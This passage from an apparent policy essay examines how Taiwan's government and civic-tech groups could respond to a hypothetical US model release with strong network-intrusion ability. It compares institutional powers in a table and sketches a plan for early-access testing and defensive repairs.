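Taiwan's civic groups can sometimes join international work that its government cannot. vTaiwan's volunteers have already worked on AI with OpenAI and a British institute, and nobody had to decide whether Taiwan was a country. Taiwanese people could likewise serve in Landemore's assembly as individuals.

### A model due for release in six weeks

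Suppose an American company says it will release a new model in 42 days. The company's own tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The Taiwanese government hears the news on the same day as everybody else.

| Who | What they could do before release | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Test further, restrict the first users or wait | Be a neutral judge of its own model |
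| The American government | Examine the model from about day 12, and perhaps order a halt | Assure the public that the review was sound while its criteria stay secret |
| The UK AI Security Institute | Test the model if the company agrees | Forbid the release |
| METR or embedded evaluators | Examine the company's evidence if it lets them in | Make the company act on a warning |
| moda | Ask for early use, scan official systems and warn companies | Demand the model or its test results |
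| g0v's volunteers | Prepare repair guides and simple tools for small firms and charities | Test a model that they cannot reach |
| Join and vTaiwan | Collect opinions | Produce a considered answer in time |

A petition on Join would be too slow. Even if it gained 5,000 signatures on the first day, the ministry would have two months to reply, and by that deadline the model would have been on sale for more than two weeks. Volunteers could open a Polis conversation at once. If it ran for four weeks, like the one on Uber, they would have two weeks left to hold a meeting and write recommendations, but the ministers who received them would have no power over the release.

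The premier could call a special meeting of his AI committee in the first week. The meeting would be most useful for deciding which hospitals, banks and power companies to protect first. In a similar plan after Claude Mythos appeared, the cybersecurity agency promised to follow new defensive tools, bring together leaders from industry, government and universities, and help small businesses. The plan did not mention civic groups, though g0v's volunteers could reach charities and neighbourhood associations that have no security staff and would not be at the meeting.

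Ministers could also try to block the AI model in Taiwan, using the system that blocks fraudulent websites. This would keep it from many Taiwanese defenders but not from attackers abroad.

Now suppose Taiwan had prepared a year earlier. A randomly selected assembly had agreed that no company should release a model with this ability until hospitals and utilities had used it for 30 days to repair their systems. moda had negotiated early access for a small team of testers, some from universities and civic groups, who would keep their methods secret but could publish their verdict. Volunteers had rehearsed sending out repairs.

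The testers could then start in the first week and report by the third week that the model was over the limit. The government could publish the finding and ask for a delay, and journalists and foreign legislators could ask the company why it disagreed. Repairs would begin a month before release instead of on release day. On these assumptions, Taiwan would have supplied a public judgment, part of the measurement and a quick response, and slow deliberation would not have delayed the process.

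So the sixth premise is partly true. Taiwan's arrangement can supply the first requirement now and could later supply the second. The plan's weakest assumption is that a developer will sign the access agreement and renew it even after an unwelcome report. Taiwan is further still from being able to halt a release, because only the American government could make the developer wait if it rejected the request for a delay.
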